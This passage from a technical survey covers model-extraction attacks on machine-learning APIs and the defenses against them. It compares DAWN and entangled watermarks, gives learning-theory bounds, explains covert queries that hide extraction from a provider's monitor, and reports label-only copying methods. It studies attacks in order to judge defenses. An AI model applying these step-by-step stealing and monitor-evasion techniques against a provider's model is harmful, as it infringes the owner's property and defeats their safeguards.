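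Szyller and colleagues protected six image classifiers at these rates and then copied them. They copied the three smaller ones with attacks from *PRADA* that build artificial queries and need only labels, and the three larger ones with Knockoff Nets, using 100,000 ImageNet photographs and full scores. The last column gives the share of triggers for which the copy repeated the false label.

| Victim | False answers | Copy's accuracy without DAWN | Copy's accuracy with DAWN | False labels repeated |
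|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits (MNIST) | 0.426% | 95% | 78.93% | 100% |
| Traffic signs, small network | 0.184% | 61.00% | 61.43% | 98.23% |
| CIFAR-10, small network | 0.068% | 60.03% | 60.95% | 71.17% |
| Traffic signs, large network | 0.047% | 97.43% | 97.72% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10, large network | 0.109% | 88.27% | 88.41% | 100% |
| Caltech256 (objects) | 0.027% | 72.74% | 71.98% | 93.54% |

Every copy passed the 50% threshold by a wide margin, so the owner could have proved theft in all six cases. (For the large traffic-sign network, the paper gives 100% in one place and 72.54% in another, but both pass.) The victim models lost less than half a percentage point of accuracy.

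In five of the six cases, the copy was as accurate as before or within a point of it, as expected from a defense that does not try to degrade the copy. The exception was the digit model, whose copy fell from 95% to about 79%. The researchers do not explain why. The false labels cannot be the whole reason, because in a separate test the same network learned 250 of them along with the full MNIST training set and still reached 97%. That took about 100 passes through the data, compared with ten for an unmarked model, so the copy may have had too little training.

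The separate test also showed when a copy might fail to learn the mark. Large networks memorised most of the 250 false labels, but a small CIFAR-10 network trained with dropout, a technique that discourages memorising, repeated only 25% of them. Its accuracy was 77%, two points lower than without dropout. Szyller and colleagues suggested that the judge could tolerate 80% mismatches in such cases because the trigger set was large. By their formula, an unrelated ten-class model would pass that test about once in 600,000 tries. A pass would be strong evidence against one named client, but if the judge tested a million trigger sets, one or two would match by luck.

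### What honest customers and owners give up

DAWN's false answers are rare but hard for a customer to notice. The shuffle keeps the victim's real scores and moves them to other classes, so if the victim was 98% sure of the right class, the customer may see 98% for a wrong one. A bank that sends only doubtful loan applications to a human officer would not catch such an error. Repeating the query returns the same false answer. Adaptive misinformation also gives wrong answers, but mostly on doubtful inputs, which a careful customer would check.

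Chakraborty and colleagues objected that deliberate errors may be unacceptable in uses such as malware detection and cancer diagnosis. Their scheme, DynaMarks, moves some probability from the top class to another class according to secret settings, and is meant to leave the model's accuracy unchanged. The owner later looks for this pattern by comparing the copy's scores with the original model's. But because the mark is in the scores, a copier who kept only the labels would presumably not reproduce it.

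The DAWN paper also points out that the defense works only when every query passes through a server that the owner controls, so it cannot protect a model that runs on customers' phones, where the owner never sees the inputs. DAWN needs only modest storage and computing time. The trigger sets of a million clients would take up at most a few terabytes, and the judge could test 100,000 of the Caltech256 sets in seven hours on a single graphics processor.

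### Entangled watermarks

Jia and colleagues returned to marks that the owner trains into the victim, and tried to make them survive copying. Ordinary training may put the mark in a part of the network that the copier's queries never activate, so they trained the victim to use the same features to recognise marked and ordinary inputs. A copier who learns from the answers to ordinary inputs would then pick up those features, and some of the mark with them.

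An owner might take images of the digit 1, add a small square and label them 9. The owner has to place the square carefully, because some marks make an image look like the target class. A horizontal line at the top of a 1, for example, makes it look like a 7, so if the chosen label were 7, models that weren't stolen would give it too. The method puts the square where it does most to mix the marked images with real images of the target class. It can then alter the images further so that a model that wasn't stolen is less likely to give the false label.

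The mixing comes from an extra term in the training loss, the soft nearest neighbour loss. For N points in two groups, it is

SNNL = −(1/N) Σᵢ ln( Σ_same e^(−‖xᵢ−xⱼ‖²/T) / Σ_all e^(−‖xᵢ−xⱼ‖²/T) )

xᵢ is the network's internal representation of image i, and T is now a temperature that sets how quickly a point's influence fades with distance. The upper sum runs over the other points in the same group as xᵢ, and the lower sum runs over every point except xᵢ. If each point's close neighbours all belong to its own group, the fraction is near 1 and the loss is near 0. If many of them belong to the other group, the loss is high.

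Four points on a line show the difference. With T = 1, if the marked images sit at 0 and 1 and the real nines at 4 and 5, the loss is about 0.0002. If the marked images sit at 0 and 2 and the real nines at 1 and 3, the loss is about 3.4.

The owner wants the groups to mix, so the total loss subtracts this term:

L = L_CE − κ · Σₗ SNNLₗ

where L_CE is the usual cross-entropy, the sum runs over the layers of the network, and κ sets how strongly the owner insists on mixing. Training alternates between batches of ordinary data, with κ at 0, and a batch of marked images together with real members of the target class, with κ above 0. The cross-entropy teaches the network to call the marked images nines, and the extra term makes it represent them like nines.

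The mark is not guaranteed to pass to a copy. In the two-number example, it was lost even though it shared a neuron with the task. Jia and colleagues therefore tested whether it does. Their attacker knew the victim's architecture and had all its training inputs but did not know the trigger. The attacker had the victim label these inputs and trained a new network on the results. In the table, the ordinary mark is a backdoor without the extra term. The middle columns give the share of marked images that the copy gave the false label, minus the rate for unmarked models.

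| Task | Copy, ordinary mark | Copy, entangled mark | Victim's accuracy, ordinary and entangled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 0.3% | 65.7% | 99.0%, 98.9% |
| Clothing | 9.0% | 58.1% | 90.5%, 90.3% |
| Spoken words | 3.6% | 41.7% | 98.1%, 97.5% |
| Clothing (ResNet) | 5.7% | 24.6% | 91.6%, 88.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 7.8% | 18.7% | 85.8%, 85.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8.3% | 21.6% | 54.1%, 53.9% |

The entangled mark survived better than the ordinary one on every task, averaging 38% compared with 6%, and lowered the victim's accuracy by 0.8 points on average. The gains are clearest in the first three rows. On CIFAR-100 the victim itself had barely learned the ordinary mark, giving the false label only 8.4% of the time, so copying had little to remove. Results also varied widely between runs, with standard deviations of 22 points for spoken words and 12 for CIFAR-10, so some copies must have carried a much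 weaker mark than the average.

Jia and colleagues calculated that an owner could claim any of these copies with 95% confidence after fewer than 100 queries. That is a much lower standard than DAWN's. A test at that level can wrongly accuse up to one unrelated model in 20. A copy with a strong mark can give the owner better evidence. Suppose a copy gave the false label for 42 of 100 marked inputs. If unrelated models gave that label 10% of the time, the chance of one matching the copy's count or exceeding it would be well below one in a trillion. For a copy at the CIFAR-10 average, 19 out of 100, the chance would be about one in 200.

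A model with an entangled watermark does not deliberately give customers wrong answers to unmarked inputs, and the method works whether the model runs on a phone or a server. But every copy carries the same mark, so the owner cannot use it to tell which customer made the copy. The owner must also keep the trigger secret, because a copier who learned it could train the mark away.

The method gets harder to use as models grow. In ResNets, a common type of deep network, Jia and colleagues could not entangle marked images from the task's own dataset without harming accuracy, so they used images from another dataset instead. The mark also weakened as the number of classes rose. Training needed 1.5 to 2 times as much data. Chakraborty and colleagues warned that poorly chosen settings can severely damage the model's accuracy.

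*Class-feature Watermark* (2025) supports the principle behind the method. It measured how closely various marks and backdoors were entangled with a model's main task, then copied the models with an attack called ActiveThief. The more entangled a mark was, the more often the copy reproduced it. The kind of mark made little difference, and even a simple sticker on the image carried over well when the network represented it much like its ordinary data.

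## The case that extraction can only be made more expensive

DAWN assumes that an attacker will end up with a working copy, and skeptics have a general argument for the same conclusion. Customers pay for predictions because they are usually right, and an input with a usually correct label can serve as a training example. Providers can give fewer, vaguer or less reliable answers, but honest customers get those answers too. On this view, a defense that doesn't ruin the service can at most increase the number of answers an attacker has to buy.

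### Extraction as a learning problem

Chandrasekaran, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2018), in *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction*, pointed out that researchers had already studied the copier's problem as active learning, in which an algorithm chooses which inputs an "oracle", often a human expert, should label. Since labels cost money, the aim is to learn from as few as possible. Usually the algorithm has to choose among real inputs, because a person cannot sensibly label a meaningless one. But an API returns an answer for any input, so the copier's problem matches a variant called query synthesis, in which the learner can make up its own inputs.

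Their definition of extraction assumes that the attacker knows the family the model belongs to, such as all linear classifiers, but not which member f* the provider holds. The attacker sends at most q inputs, receives a label for each, and produces a copy f̂. This is an ε-extraction attack with confidence γ if

Pr[Err(f̂) ≤ ε] ≥ γ

for every f* in the family, where Err measures how far the copy is from the original. Now take any query-synthesis algorithm that learns members of this family to within ε, with probability 1 − δ, from q labels. An attacker who runs it against the API has an ε-extraction attack with q queries and confidence 1 − δ. The proof is that short, because the API does exactly what the oracle did.

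Better learning algorithms are therefore also better attacks. For kernel support vector machines, a type of nonlinear classifier, Chandrasekaran and colleagues used a rule from the active-learning literature to choose inputs. Their attack needed 5 to 224 times fewer queries than the method of Tramèr and colleagues, though on three of the four datasets the copy was three or four percentage points less accurate.

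### The guarantee for linear classifiers

A linear classifier with d features labels an input x by the sign of w·x, so the attacker has to find the direction of w. With one feature, this means finding the point on a line where the label changes. Locating that point to one part in a thousand takes about a thousand labels with random examples, but only ten with binary search.

Chosen queries keep their advantage over random examples when there are more features. The error ε is the distance between the true direction and the copy's, both scaled to length 1. With d features, the number of labels needed to learn from random examples grows roughly as d/ε. For a query-synthesis algorithm by Ibrahim Alabdulmohsin and colleagues, it grows only as d log(1/ε), and in experiments the algorithm needed about 2d log(1/ε) labels. Reducing the error from 0.01 to 0.0001 therefore takes about a hundred times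 as many random examples but only twice as many chosen queries.

Chandrasekaran and colleagues ran this algorithm on a digit classifier with 64 features, and it took 700 queries to reach an error of 0.001 and 900 to reach 0.0001. At the lower error, the copy would disagree with the original on about one input in 31,000, if the inputs were spread evenly in all directions. At Amazon's price of $0.0001 per query, the 900 queries cost nine cents. With exact scores, equation solving would need about 65 queries, so withholding the scores raises the price of copying this model from less than one cent to nine.

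An algorithm that Eyal Kushilevitz and Yishay Mansour published in the early 1990s gives a similar guarantee for decision trees with yes-or-no features. It learns them from labels alone, using a number of queries polynomial in the number of features, the size of the tree and 1/ε, whereas the label-only method known to Tramèr and colleagues needed a number that grew exponentially with the tree's depth. The error here is the share of wrong labels on uniformly random inputs, which may differ from the share on real customers' inputs.

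### What random errors cost the copier

A provider could occasionally return a wrong label. This hurts an attacker who uses binary search, because one wrong label sends the search into the wrong half of the line, and it cannot recover. The attacker can counter this by repeating each query.

Suppose a two-class API gives the wrong label one time in ten, independently each time. If the copier sends the same query three times and takes the majority label, the result is wrong only when at least two answers are wrong. The probability of exactly two wrong answers is 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 = 0.027, and the probability of three is 0.1³ = 0.001, so the error falls from 10% to 2.8%. The table applies this calculation to the 900 queries of the digit attack.

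| Times the copier asks | Majority wrong | Wrong labels expected among 900 | Fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 90 | $0.09 |
| 3 | 2.8% | 25 | $0.27 |
| 5 | 0.86% | 8 | $0.45 |
| 9 | 0.089% | 0.8 | $0.81 |
| 15 | 0.0034% | 0.03 | $1.35 |

With 15 repeats, the copier has about a 97% chance of getting all 900 labels right. Chandrasekaran and colleagues proved a general version. Let ρ be the highest probability of a wrong label for any input, and suppose that it is below one half. If an attack needs q₀ queries without the defense and succeeds with probability 1 − δ, then repeating each query and taking the majority succeeds with probability at least 1 − 2δ after

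q = 8/(1 − 2ρ)² · q₀ · ln(q₀/δ)

queries. For ρ = 0.1, q₀ = 900 and δ = 0.05, this comes to about 110,000 queries, or $11. The formula is a cautious upper limit, which is why it is so much higher than the table's figures. It rises steeply as ρ approaches one half, but at one half the provider might as well toss a coin.

A noise-tolerant learning algorithm works better for a copier than plain repetition. When Chandrasekaran and colleagues tried one with 40% of labels flipped, it copied the digit classifier to the same precision in 36,546 queries. The defense raised the fee from nine cents to $3.65, and it would have given honest customers wrong answers two times in five.

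### When the same input always gets the same answer

The proof assumes that each repeated query gets a fresh random answer. A provider can instead fix the answer to each input, as DAWN does with its keyed hash, and the error then stays at 10% however often the copier repeats the query.

But the copier can send many different inputs once each and let the errors cancel. With a linear classifier, for example, the copier can multiply each input by its label (+1 or −1), add up the results and use the direction of the sum as the estimate of w. As long as most labels are right, the components along w accumulate, while those perpendicular to w tend to cancel.

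Suppose a classifier has two features and its weight vector w points along the horizontal axis. The copier sends ten inputs spaced evenly around a circle and estimates the direction of w by adding up the inputs, each multiplied by its label of +1 or −1. If all ten labels are correct, the sum is (6.47, 0), which is exactly the right direction. If the label of the input at 36 degrees is wrong, the sum is (4.85, −1.18), so the estimate is off by 13.6 degrees and the copy disagrees with the original on 7.6% of the circle. With 1,000 inputs and a fixed error on one in ten of them, the estimate would typically be off by about 1.5 degrees. The copy would then agree with the original on about 99% of inputs, even though only 90% of the labels it learned from were correct.

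Fixed answers still help the provider, because the copier loses most of the advantage of choosing inputs. With averaging, the number of queries grows as 1/ε² instead of log(1/ε). Chandrasekaran and colleagues used averaging against a defense that makes most of its errors near the decision boundary, where ρ can reach one half and the majority-vote theorem no longer applies. An error of 0.1 took up to 10,000 queries ($1), and an error of 0.001 took about ten million ($1,000). They still considered input-dependent noise the most promising direction for defenses.

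### Queries that a monitor cannot recognise

This argument may also apply to monitors, even though a monitor can refuse to answer a copier. In *Covert Learning* (2021), Canetti and Karchmer asked whether a learner could choose queries that are useful to the learner but meaningless to an observer. Their main example is a biologist whose experiments are all public but who wants nobody else to learn from them. They also applied the idea to model extraction, with the provider's monitor as the observer, and named the extraction monitor and PRADA as examples of such defenses.

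A covert learning algorithm must meet two conditions. The learner must end up with a model almost as good as the best one in the chosen family. An efficient program must also be able to use only random inputs and their labels to produce a fake record of queries and answers that no efficient test can distinguish from the real one. A monitor that sees the whole exchange then cannot tell the copier from a customer who sends random inputs. Covert learning is only meaningful for models that are hard to learn from random examples, because otherwise the observer could learn the model too.

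Canetti and Karchmer's simplest case is the parity function, which returns 1 if an odd number of the input bits in a secret set are 1. Recovering the secret set from random examples, some of them randomly mislabeled, is the learning parity with noise (LPN) problem. Cryptographers believe no efficient algorithm can solve it and have built encryption schemes on that belief.

The learner hides each query under a mask. Suppose the input has six bits and the secret set is bits 2 and 5. The copier wants to know whether bit 2 is in the set, which the query 010000 would reveal to both sides. Leaving out label noise, the procedure is:

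1. The copier requests labels for random inputs, including 110101 and 101011. Both labels are 1.
2. The copier secretly picks these two and adds them bit by bit, so that 1 + 1 = 0. The sum is 011110.
3. The copier flips a random bit, here the last, to get the mask 011111.
4. The copier adds the mask to the real query and sends the result, 001111. The API returns 1.
5. The copier subtracts the two known labels: 1 − 1 − 1 is odd, so the answer to the real query is 1, and bit 2 is in the set.

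The monitor has no record of which inputs went into the mask or which bit the copier flipped. With long inputs, distinguishing masked queries from random ones would amount to solving a learning parity with noise (LPN) problem. Flipping bit 2 or 5 would have made the decoded answer wrong, so the copier has to keep such flips rare. For decision trees, individual answers often decode wrongly, and the algorithm combines the whole set.

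The results cover these cases, all for inputs made of n bits:

| What the copier learns | What the proof assumes |
|---|---|
| Parity functions with noisy labels | LPN is hard even when only about one label in √n is wrong |
| The strong correlations between any yes-or-no function and parities of at most about log n bits | Standard LPN is hard even for algorithms that run in sub-exponential time |
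| The best approximation to a yes-or-no function by a decision tree of polynomial size | The same |
| Functions that depend on only about log n of the bits | No hardness assumption, but the copier needs random examples that the observer never sees |

In the last three cases, the copy has to be accurate only on uniformly random inputs, where each bit is an independent coin toss.

Karchmer later extended the argument from two particular monitors to every efficient defense that looks for extraction in the distribution of a client's queries. Such a defense is complete if honest clients can use the model freely, and sound if it stops clients who are extracting it. If the sub-exponential LPN assumption holds, no such defense can be sound and meet even a basic form of completeness for models that polynomial-size decision trees can compute. The attack does not need to adapt to the monitor or know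 how it works. Karchmer also relaxed the requirement of uniform inputs to allow some distributions with independent features, but only for functions of about log n features.

Independence is a demanding condition. A loan applicant's age, income and job are related, and the pixels of a photograph are much more so. If every honest customer sends photographs, a monitor can easily spot random bits and block them without contradicting the theorem. The result also does not cover checks that ignore the queries, such as verifying a customer's identity.

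Later work has tried to avoid relying on LPN. *Locally Covert Learning* (Holmgren and Jawale, 2023) splits the learner's queries among k servers so that no single observer sees them all, but the number of queries grows exponentially with k. This resembles a copier using accounts the provider cannot link. According to *Covert Quantum Learning* (2025), which Karchmer co-wrote, it is not obvious that a learner with a single oracle could avoid assumptions like LPN without vastly weakening the observer.

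### The economic view

If a provider can only raise the price of copying, the question is how far. A developer who builds a classifier without copying needs inputs, labels and computing time. A copier needs the same things but buys the labels from the API. Copying therefore saves money on labels when

m × p < h

where p is the fee per query, h is the cost of a label from a person, and m is the factor by which a defense increases the number of queries.

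If a person labels photographs for two cents each, 50,000 labels would cost $1,000, while querying the API for them would cost $5 at Amazon's price. Even a 64-fold increase in queries, the most that Lee and colleagues measured for copying from labels, would raise the fees only to $320, provided the copier could find 3.2 million suitable photographs. The defense would have to multiply the queries by 200 to make copying cost as much as hiring the labeler. If a radiologist labeled scans at $5 each, the defense would have to multiply the queries by 50,000.

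The provider could raise its fee instead, but to close the gap it would have to charge two cents per prediction, and customers could hire people for that price. Customers use an API because its answers cost less than a person's, which also makes it the cheapest source of training labels. The provider could also charge heavy users more, as Kesarwani and colleagues suggested, or make them solve a computing puzzle before each answer. Both work only if the provider can tell copiers from other heavy users.

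Defenses have more effect on customers who are deciding whether to copy a model or keep paying for it. If each prediction costs $0.0001 and an attack takes 50,000 queries and $25 of computing time, copying saves money for anyone who needs more than 300,000 predictions. A defense that multiplied the number of queries by 64 would raise that threshold to about 3.45 million. It would deter customers whose needs fall between those two figures, but not the largest customers, who have the most to gain from copying.

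The cost of an attack can also fall after the provider has chosen its defense. Sanyal, Addepalli and Babu (2022), in *Towards Data-Free Model Stealing in a Hard Label Setting*, copied an image classifier from labels alone with about 8 million queries, while an earlier method needed 4 billion. At Amazon's price, this lowers the fee from $400,000 to $800.

A tutorial at EMNLP 2023, a language processing conference, contrasted the $4.6 million cost of developing GPT-3 with about $600 for a small but competitive imitation. Even if copying became a hundred times more expensive, it would still cost only about 1% as much as developing the original. However, the comparison makes copying look cheaper than it was, because the $600 model, Stanford's Alpaca, was a fine-tuned version of a language model that Meta had already trained, and it did not match everything GPT-3 could do.

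### What the theorems leave open for deep networks

Chandrasekaran and colleagues proved that a learning algorithm with a known query count can be turned into an extraction attack. Sanyal and colleagues cited this work as proof that model extraction is inevitable, but the theorems do not go that far, because no such algorithm is known for deep networks in general. The usual way to analyze such an algorithm is to track the set of models that still fit the answers and show that each query shrinks it. Chandrasekaran and colleagues wrote that this becomes very complicated for deep networks and left it to future work.

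Other assumptions also hold less well for such models. The attacker has to know which family the model belongs to, and the theory barely covers attackers who train one kind of model on the answers of another. For some target models, active learning also needs about as many labels as learning from random examples.

Majority voting partly carries over to other models. If label errors are rare enough and drawn anew for each query, a copier can repeat every query, keep the most common label, and then use any attack that works on clean labels. But this shows only that random label flips add little protection to a network that someone could already copy.

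More recent theory covers more kinds of model. *From Counterfactuals to Trees* gives limits on the number of queries for random forests and other sums of decision trees, along with algorithms that provably copy them perfectly. Adi Shamir and colleagues devised a polynomial-time attack that recovers a neural network's weights, which Schneier, in *Model Extraction from Neural Networks*, called "much more theoretical than practical". *Model Privacy* (2025) criticized proposals for both stealing and protecting models for often lacking a theoretical foundation or common standard of evaluation.

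A deep network can compute any decision tree. Covert learning therefore implies that, if the LPN assumption holds, no efficient monitor can be guaranteed both to protect every network and to leave alone customers who send random bits. A monitor might still work for a particular image classifier, but researchers have to test that by experiment.

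## Are class labels enough to copy a model?

For most kinds of model, only experiments can show how well a copier does with labels alone. If labels produce nearly as good a copy as scores do for a similar number of queries, withholding the scores protects very little. Distorting the scores while keeping the top label protects no more than withholding them, because the copier can ignore the scores and use the label.

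### Small models

Tramèr and colleagues repeated their attacks on small models using only class labels. In the simplest version, they sent random inputs and trained a copy on the answers. In another, they searched along lines between inputs for points close to the victim's decision boundaries and trained on those. In the third, adaptive retraining, they split the query budget over several rounds. They first trained a copy on random inputs, then in each later round queried the inputs about which the current copy was least certain and retrained it.

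The table gives average numbers of queries. The prices use Amazon's fee of $0.0001 per prediction.

| Victim | Queries with scores | Queries with labels only | Agreement with labels only | Price with labels only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-class logistic regression | 41 | 827 | over 99% | $0.08 |
| Softmax regression | 260 | 26,000 | over 99.9% | $2.60 |
| Network with 20 hidden units | 5,410 | 108,200 | 99.16% | $10.82 |

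For logistic regression, adaptive retraining worked best when the attacker made few queries. With more queries, the 2005 attack by Lowd and Meek did better. That attack finds points almost exactly on the boundary and computes the weights from them, which took about 2,050 queries on average. It fails if the service itself turns categories such as a person's occupation into numbers, because the attacker can no longer move smoothly along a line of inputs. Adaptive retraining still worked about as well in that case.

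On softmax models, adaptive retraining again did best, but it needed 100 queries per parameter. The line searches did no better than random inputs, possibly because the attacker had to divide the searches among several boundaries. A ten-class model can have up to 45 boundaries, one for each pair of classes. The most expensive softmax model to copy was the digit recogniser, which has 650 parameters and took 65,000 queries, costing $6.50 instead of seven cents.

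For the small neural networks, neither adaptive retraining nor line search worked much better than random inputs. The copies agreed with the original models on 99.16% of test inputs and 98.24% of inputs drawn at random from the whole input space. With scores, a twentieth of the queries had given more than 99.9% agreement, so the scores helped more than the table suggests. Tramèr and colleagues doubted that copying a model this way would save a customer money, since the customer would need more than 108,200 predictions before the copy paid for itself.

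A support vector machine returns only a class, so it has no confidence scores to withhold. Researchers still copied nonlinear support vector machines with over 99% agreement, using about 2,050 queries on average.

### Two studies of handwritten digits

Researchers have reported very different benefits from scores for deep networks, even on the same MNIST digits. Lee and colleagues found that a copier with scores reached 97% agreement using 300 images, while a copier with labels reached only 96% using 19,200, or 64 times as many. These figures count the images the attacker held, and the experiment allowed up to 50,000 queries. The gap was much smaller on CIFAR-10, where reaching 78% agreement took 4,800 queries with scores and 19,200 with labels.

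*PRADA* reports that copies trained on scores were barely better than copies trained on labels alone. With 5 to 50 natural images per class, scores raised agreement with the original model by at most three percentage points, on both digits and traffic signs. Using ten times as many images raised it by 23 points on digits and 29 on signs. If agreement grows steadily with each tenfold increase, about a third more images would give the same three-point gain.

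Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of measure. Once a copy reaches 96% agreement, each further point takes many images, so a one-point difference can look like a 64-fold difference in the number of images needed. This cannot be the whole explanation, because Lee and colleagues found that copying from labels was especially slow at the start, when agreement was still rising quickly.

The training procedure may account for some of the rest. Lee and colleagues always trained for 16,000 steps of 64 images, so a copier with 300 images went through the whole set about 3,400 times, with small random shifts. The *PRADA* copiers searched for the best number of passes, between 10 and 320, and used dropout to discourage memorising. *Black-Box Dissector* found that copies trained on labels tend to overfit, learning their training examples too closely and doing worse on new ones. A copier who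 guards against overfitting should therefore lose less by not having scores.

### What scores add to an evasion attack

Scores helped more when the copier wanted to make adversarial examples. The table shows the share of these examples that fooled the victim model when the *PRADA* copiers had 50 natural images per class.

| Victim and aim | Copy trained on labels | Copy trained on scores |
|---|---|---|
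| Digits, a particular wrong answer | 16% | 20% |
| Digits, any wrong answer | 48% | 65% |
| Traffic signs, a particular wrong answer | 25% | 35% |

For traffic signs, scores hardly mattered when the goal was to cause any wrong answer, because copies trained on five labeled images per class already succeeded 91% of the time.

A copy trained on scores also learns how close an image is to a decision boundary and which class lies on the other side. Two copies can therefore label ordinary images equally well but differ in how useful they are for evasion.

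Lee and colleagues saw a similar effect on CIFAR-10. Their label-only copy learned to match the victim model's top labels fairly quickly, but its scores still differed considerably from the victim's after 19,200 queries. Having only labels would hurt a copier who wants to sell fraud probabilities more than one who wants to sell yes-or-no answers.

### Why large networks differ from small ones

The largest network that Tramèr and colleagues copied had 2,225 parameters, while the digit network in *PRADA* had 486,011. At 100 label queries per parameter, copying the digit network would take about 49 million queries and cost $4,900. But the *PRADA* attackers reached about 97% agreement using 102,400 label queries, or roughly one for every five parameters.

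They could do this because they wanted agreement only on digits, while Tramèr and colleagues also measured agreement over the whole input space. Nearly all possible 784-pixel images look like noise, and someone copying a digit classifier does not need to match the victim model's labels for them.

The digit copier also started from real images. A well-trained network gives a clearly written 7 a probability close to 1 for "7", so its scores add little information beyond its label. Random inputs are more likely to get intermediate scores, which provide useful equations for copying a small model. Scores therefore have a greater advantage over labels when the victim's predictions on the copier's inputs are less certain. By that reasoning, scores should matter more to a Knockoff Nets attacker, who queries a bird classifier with photographs of furniture, than to someone who has photographs of birds.

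### Rounded scores and deep networks

*ES Attack* (Yuan, Ding and colleagues, 2020) tested rounding on networks far larger than the softmax models of 2016. The attacker starts with no images, so it sends the victim random noise and trains a copy on the victim's scores. It then picks random target scores, such as 0.6 for one class and 0.4 for another, and alters a noisy image until the copy returns those scores. It sends the altered images to the victim, retrains the copy on the victim's scores, and repeats this hundreds of times. The copy learns from these images even though people cannot recognise anything in them.

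The table gives accuracy. For the last column, the provider returned only the top class and its score, and the attacker divided the remaining probability equally among the other classes. If a ten-class model returned a score of 0.91, for example, the attacker assigned 0.01 to each of the other nine classes.

| Victim's task | Victim | Copy, full scores | Copy, two decimals | Copy, top class and its score |
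|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 95.94% | 93.19% | 92.58% | 88.76% |
| CIFAR-10 | 91.93% | 80.79% | 80.31% | 69.64% |
| Digits | 99.10% | 92.03% | 96.69% | 95.43% |
| Japanese characters | 95.67% | 90.37% | 90.03% | 91.11% |

Rounding to two decimals lowered the copy's score by less than one point on three of the tasks and raised it by more than four on digits. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the uncertainty from rounding can sometimes help training. The improvement on digits may also mean that results vary by several points between runs, in which case the smaller differences in the table mean little.

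Hiding all but the top class did more, but the effect was large only on CIFAR-10, where the copy lost 11 points. This defense still reveals more than a bare label, because the attacker sees how confident the victim was. Yuan and colleagues came closest to testing labels alone when they rounded probabilities to no decimals, so that the API reported every class as 0 or 1. A class with a probability above one half appears as 1, and an input with no such class gets only zeros. Even then, the copies for digits and Japanese characters were more than 80% accurate.

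The attack takes about 120 million queries for the simpler tasks and 750 million for CIFAR-10, which the researchers estimated would cost $30,000 and $187,500 in fees. They considered this much cheaper than hiring experts and collecting data, but it is too expensive for most customers who merely want to avoid paying for predictions. At the same fee per query, an attacker with suitable photographs could send 30,000 queries for $7.50.

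### Copying image classifiers from labels and photographs

Attackers who use public photographs need far fewer queries, but the first such attacks relied on scores. *Black-Box Dissector* reports that their accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell by up to 30.5% when the victim returned only labels, but Orekondy and colleagues had found that a copy trained on labels was often within one point of a copy trained on scores. The networks' starting points may explain some of the difference. *PRADA* notes that attacks on harder tasks such as CIFAR-10 had started with both the victim and the copy already trained on ImageNet. Such a copy can already recognise many objects, so it has less to learn from the victim's answers.

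In an example from *Black-Box Dissector*, a bird classifier gave one ImageNet photograph a score of 0.136 for Anna's hummingbird and 0.117 for the common yellowthroat, each because of a different part of the picture. A label-only API would return only "Anna's hummingbird", so the copier would not learn that the yellowthroat scored almost as high.

The attack tries to recover the hidden class by covering part of the photograph:

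1. It trains a copy on the labels collected so far.
2. For each photograph, it computes which region most influenced the copy's answer.
3. It covers a rectangle, usually in that region, with random pixels. It makes several such versions and keeps the one that most reduces the copy's confidence in the original label.
4. It sends the most promising covered photographs to the victim and adds the new labels to the training data.

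If covering the hummingbird region changes the victim's label to "common yellowthroat", the copier has found the second class. If the label stays the same, the copy was relying on the wrong part of the picture, and the label for the covered photograph helps correct it. Each covered photograph uses one query.

The attack also trains the copy on its own predictions for photographs that the attacker has not sent to the victim. It covers random parts of each photograph, averages the copy's scores for the covered versions, and uses the average as a soft label. This requires no queries and reduces overfitting.

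The attack's targets were four ResNet-34 networks, a common design for image classifiers. The attacker drew on 1.2 million unlabeled ImageNet photographs and sent 30,000 queries. The table compares Knockoff Nets, using labels only, with the better of two versions of the attack, which differ in how they choose photographs.

| Victim's task | Victim's accuracy | Knockoff Nets copy | Dissector copy | Dissector copy's agreement |
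|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 91.56% | 74.44% | 80.47% | 82.14% |
| House numbers | 96.45% | 84.50% | 91.57% | 92.33% |
| Objects (Caltech256) | 78.40% | 55.28% | 63.75% | 66.34% |
| Birds (CUB200) | 77.10% | 28.03% | 44.43% | 48.46% |

Labels were nearly enough to copy the house-number model but clearly not enough for the bird model, where the copy gave the same answer as the victim less than half the time. With 200 species, 30,000 queries give an average of 150 labels per species, and the ImageNet photographs are unlikely to be spread evenly among them. More queries would presumably help, so the results in the table are not an upper limit on what labels can achieve.

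Ordinary tuning also affected the copy's accuracy. On CIFAR-10, removing the covering step lowered it from 80.47% to 76.12%, and removing the self-teaching step lowered it to 79.02%. Doubling the weight decay, a standard setting that discourages overfitting, raised it to 81.65%. An evaluation with a badly tuned copier can therefore make labels look less useful than they are.

Adversarial examples built on the CIFAR-10 copy fooled the victim 76.63% of the time, compared with 57.85% for those built on the Knockoff Nets copy. The researchers also attacked a waste-sorting classifier sold on Amazon's marketplace. On a public set of 2,527 images, their copy was 12.63 and 7.32 points more accurate than the copies from two earlier attacks.

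### Labels without suitable photographs

The label-only attack by Sanyal and colleagues works without photographs related to the victim's task. It trains a generator to produce images that resemble a set of unrelated pictures. For a CIFAR-10 victim, these pictures came from 10 or 40 other classes or showed overlapping shapes on a plain background. The attacker sends the generated images to the victim and trains the copy on the labels it returns.

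With labels only, the attacker also has to make sure that every class appears. If the generator produces only images that the victim calls "cat" or "dog", a score vector would still say something about "fox", but a label says nothing. The attack therefore adds a term to the generator's loss:

L = Σⱼ αⱼ ln αⱼ

where αⱼ is the average probability that the copy gives to class j over a batch of images. The term is lowest when all classes are equally common. For three classes, it is −1.10 if each has a third of the probability and −0.39 if the averages are 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05. The attacker uses the copy's probabilities here because the victim's are hidden.

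The attack on CIFAR-10 used about 8.1 million queries, including 100,000 to get the copy and the generator started. Sanyal and colleagues compared it with two earlier attacks that also generated their images but saw the victim's scores, and which took around 20 million queries. The label-only copy had comparable accuracy, and with access to the scores, their attack beat the earlier ones by about three points. Better ways of generating inputs had thus made up for the loss of the scores.

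The attack was also applied to CIFAR-100, which has ten times as many classes as CIFAR-10. However, it uses 8.1 million queries, 270 times as many as *Black-Box Dissector*. By hiding its scores, a provider can still force an attacker who lacks suitable images to make many queries.

### Recovering the exact network

These copies all imitate the victim's answers, but none reproduces its parameters. Cryptographers have asked whether labels also determine the parameters of a ReLU network, in which each neuron passes on positive values and replaces negative ones with zero. The network's decision boundary is made of flat pieces that meet at bends. A bend occurs where a neuron switches between zero and a positive value, so the positions and angles of the bends contain information about the weights. An attacker can trace the boundary using only labels, by searching for points where the label changes.

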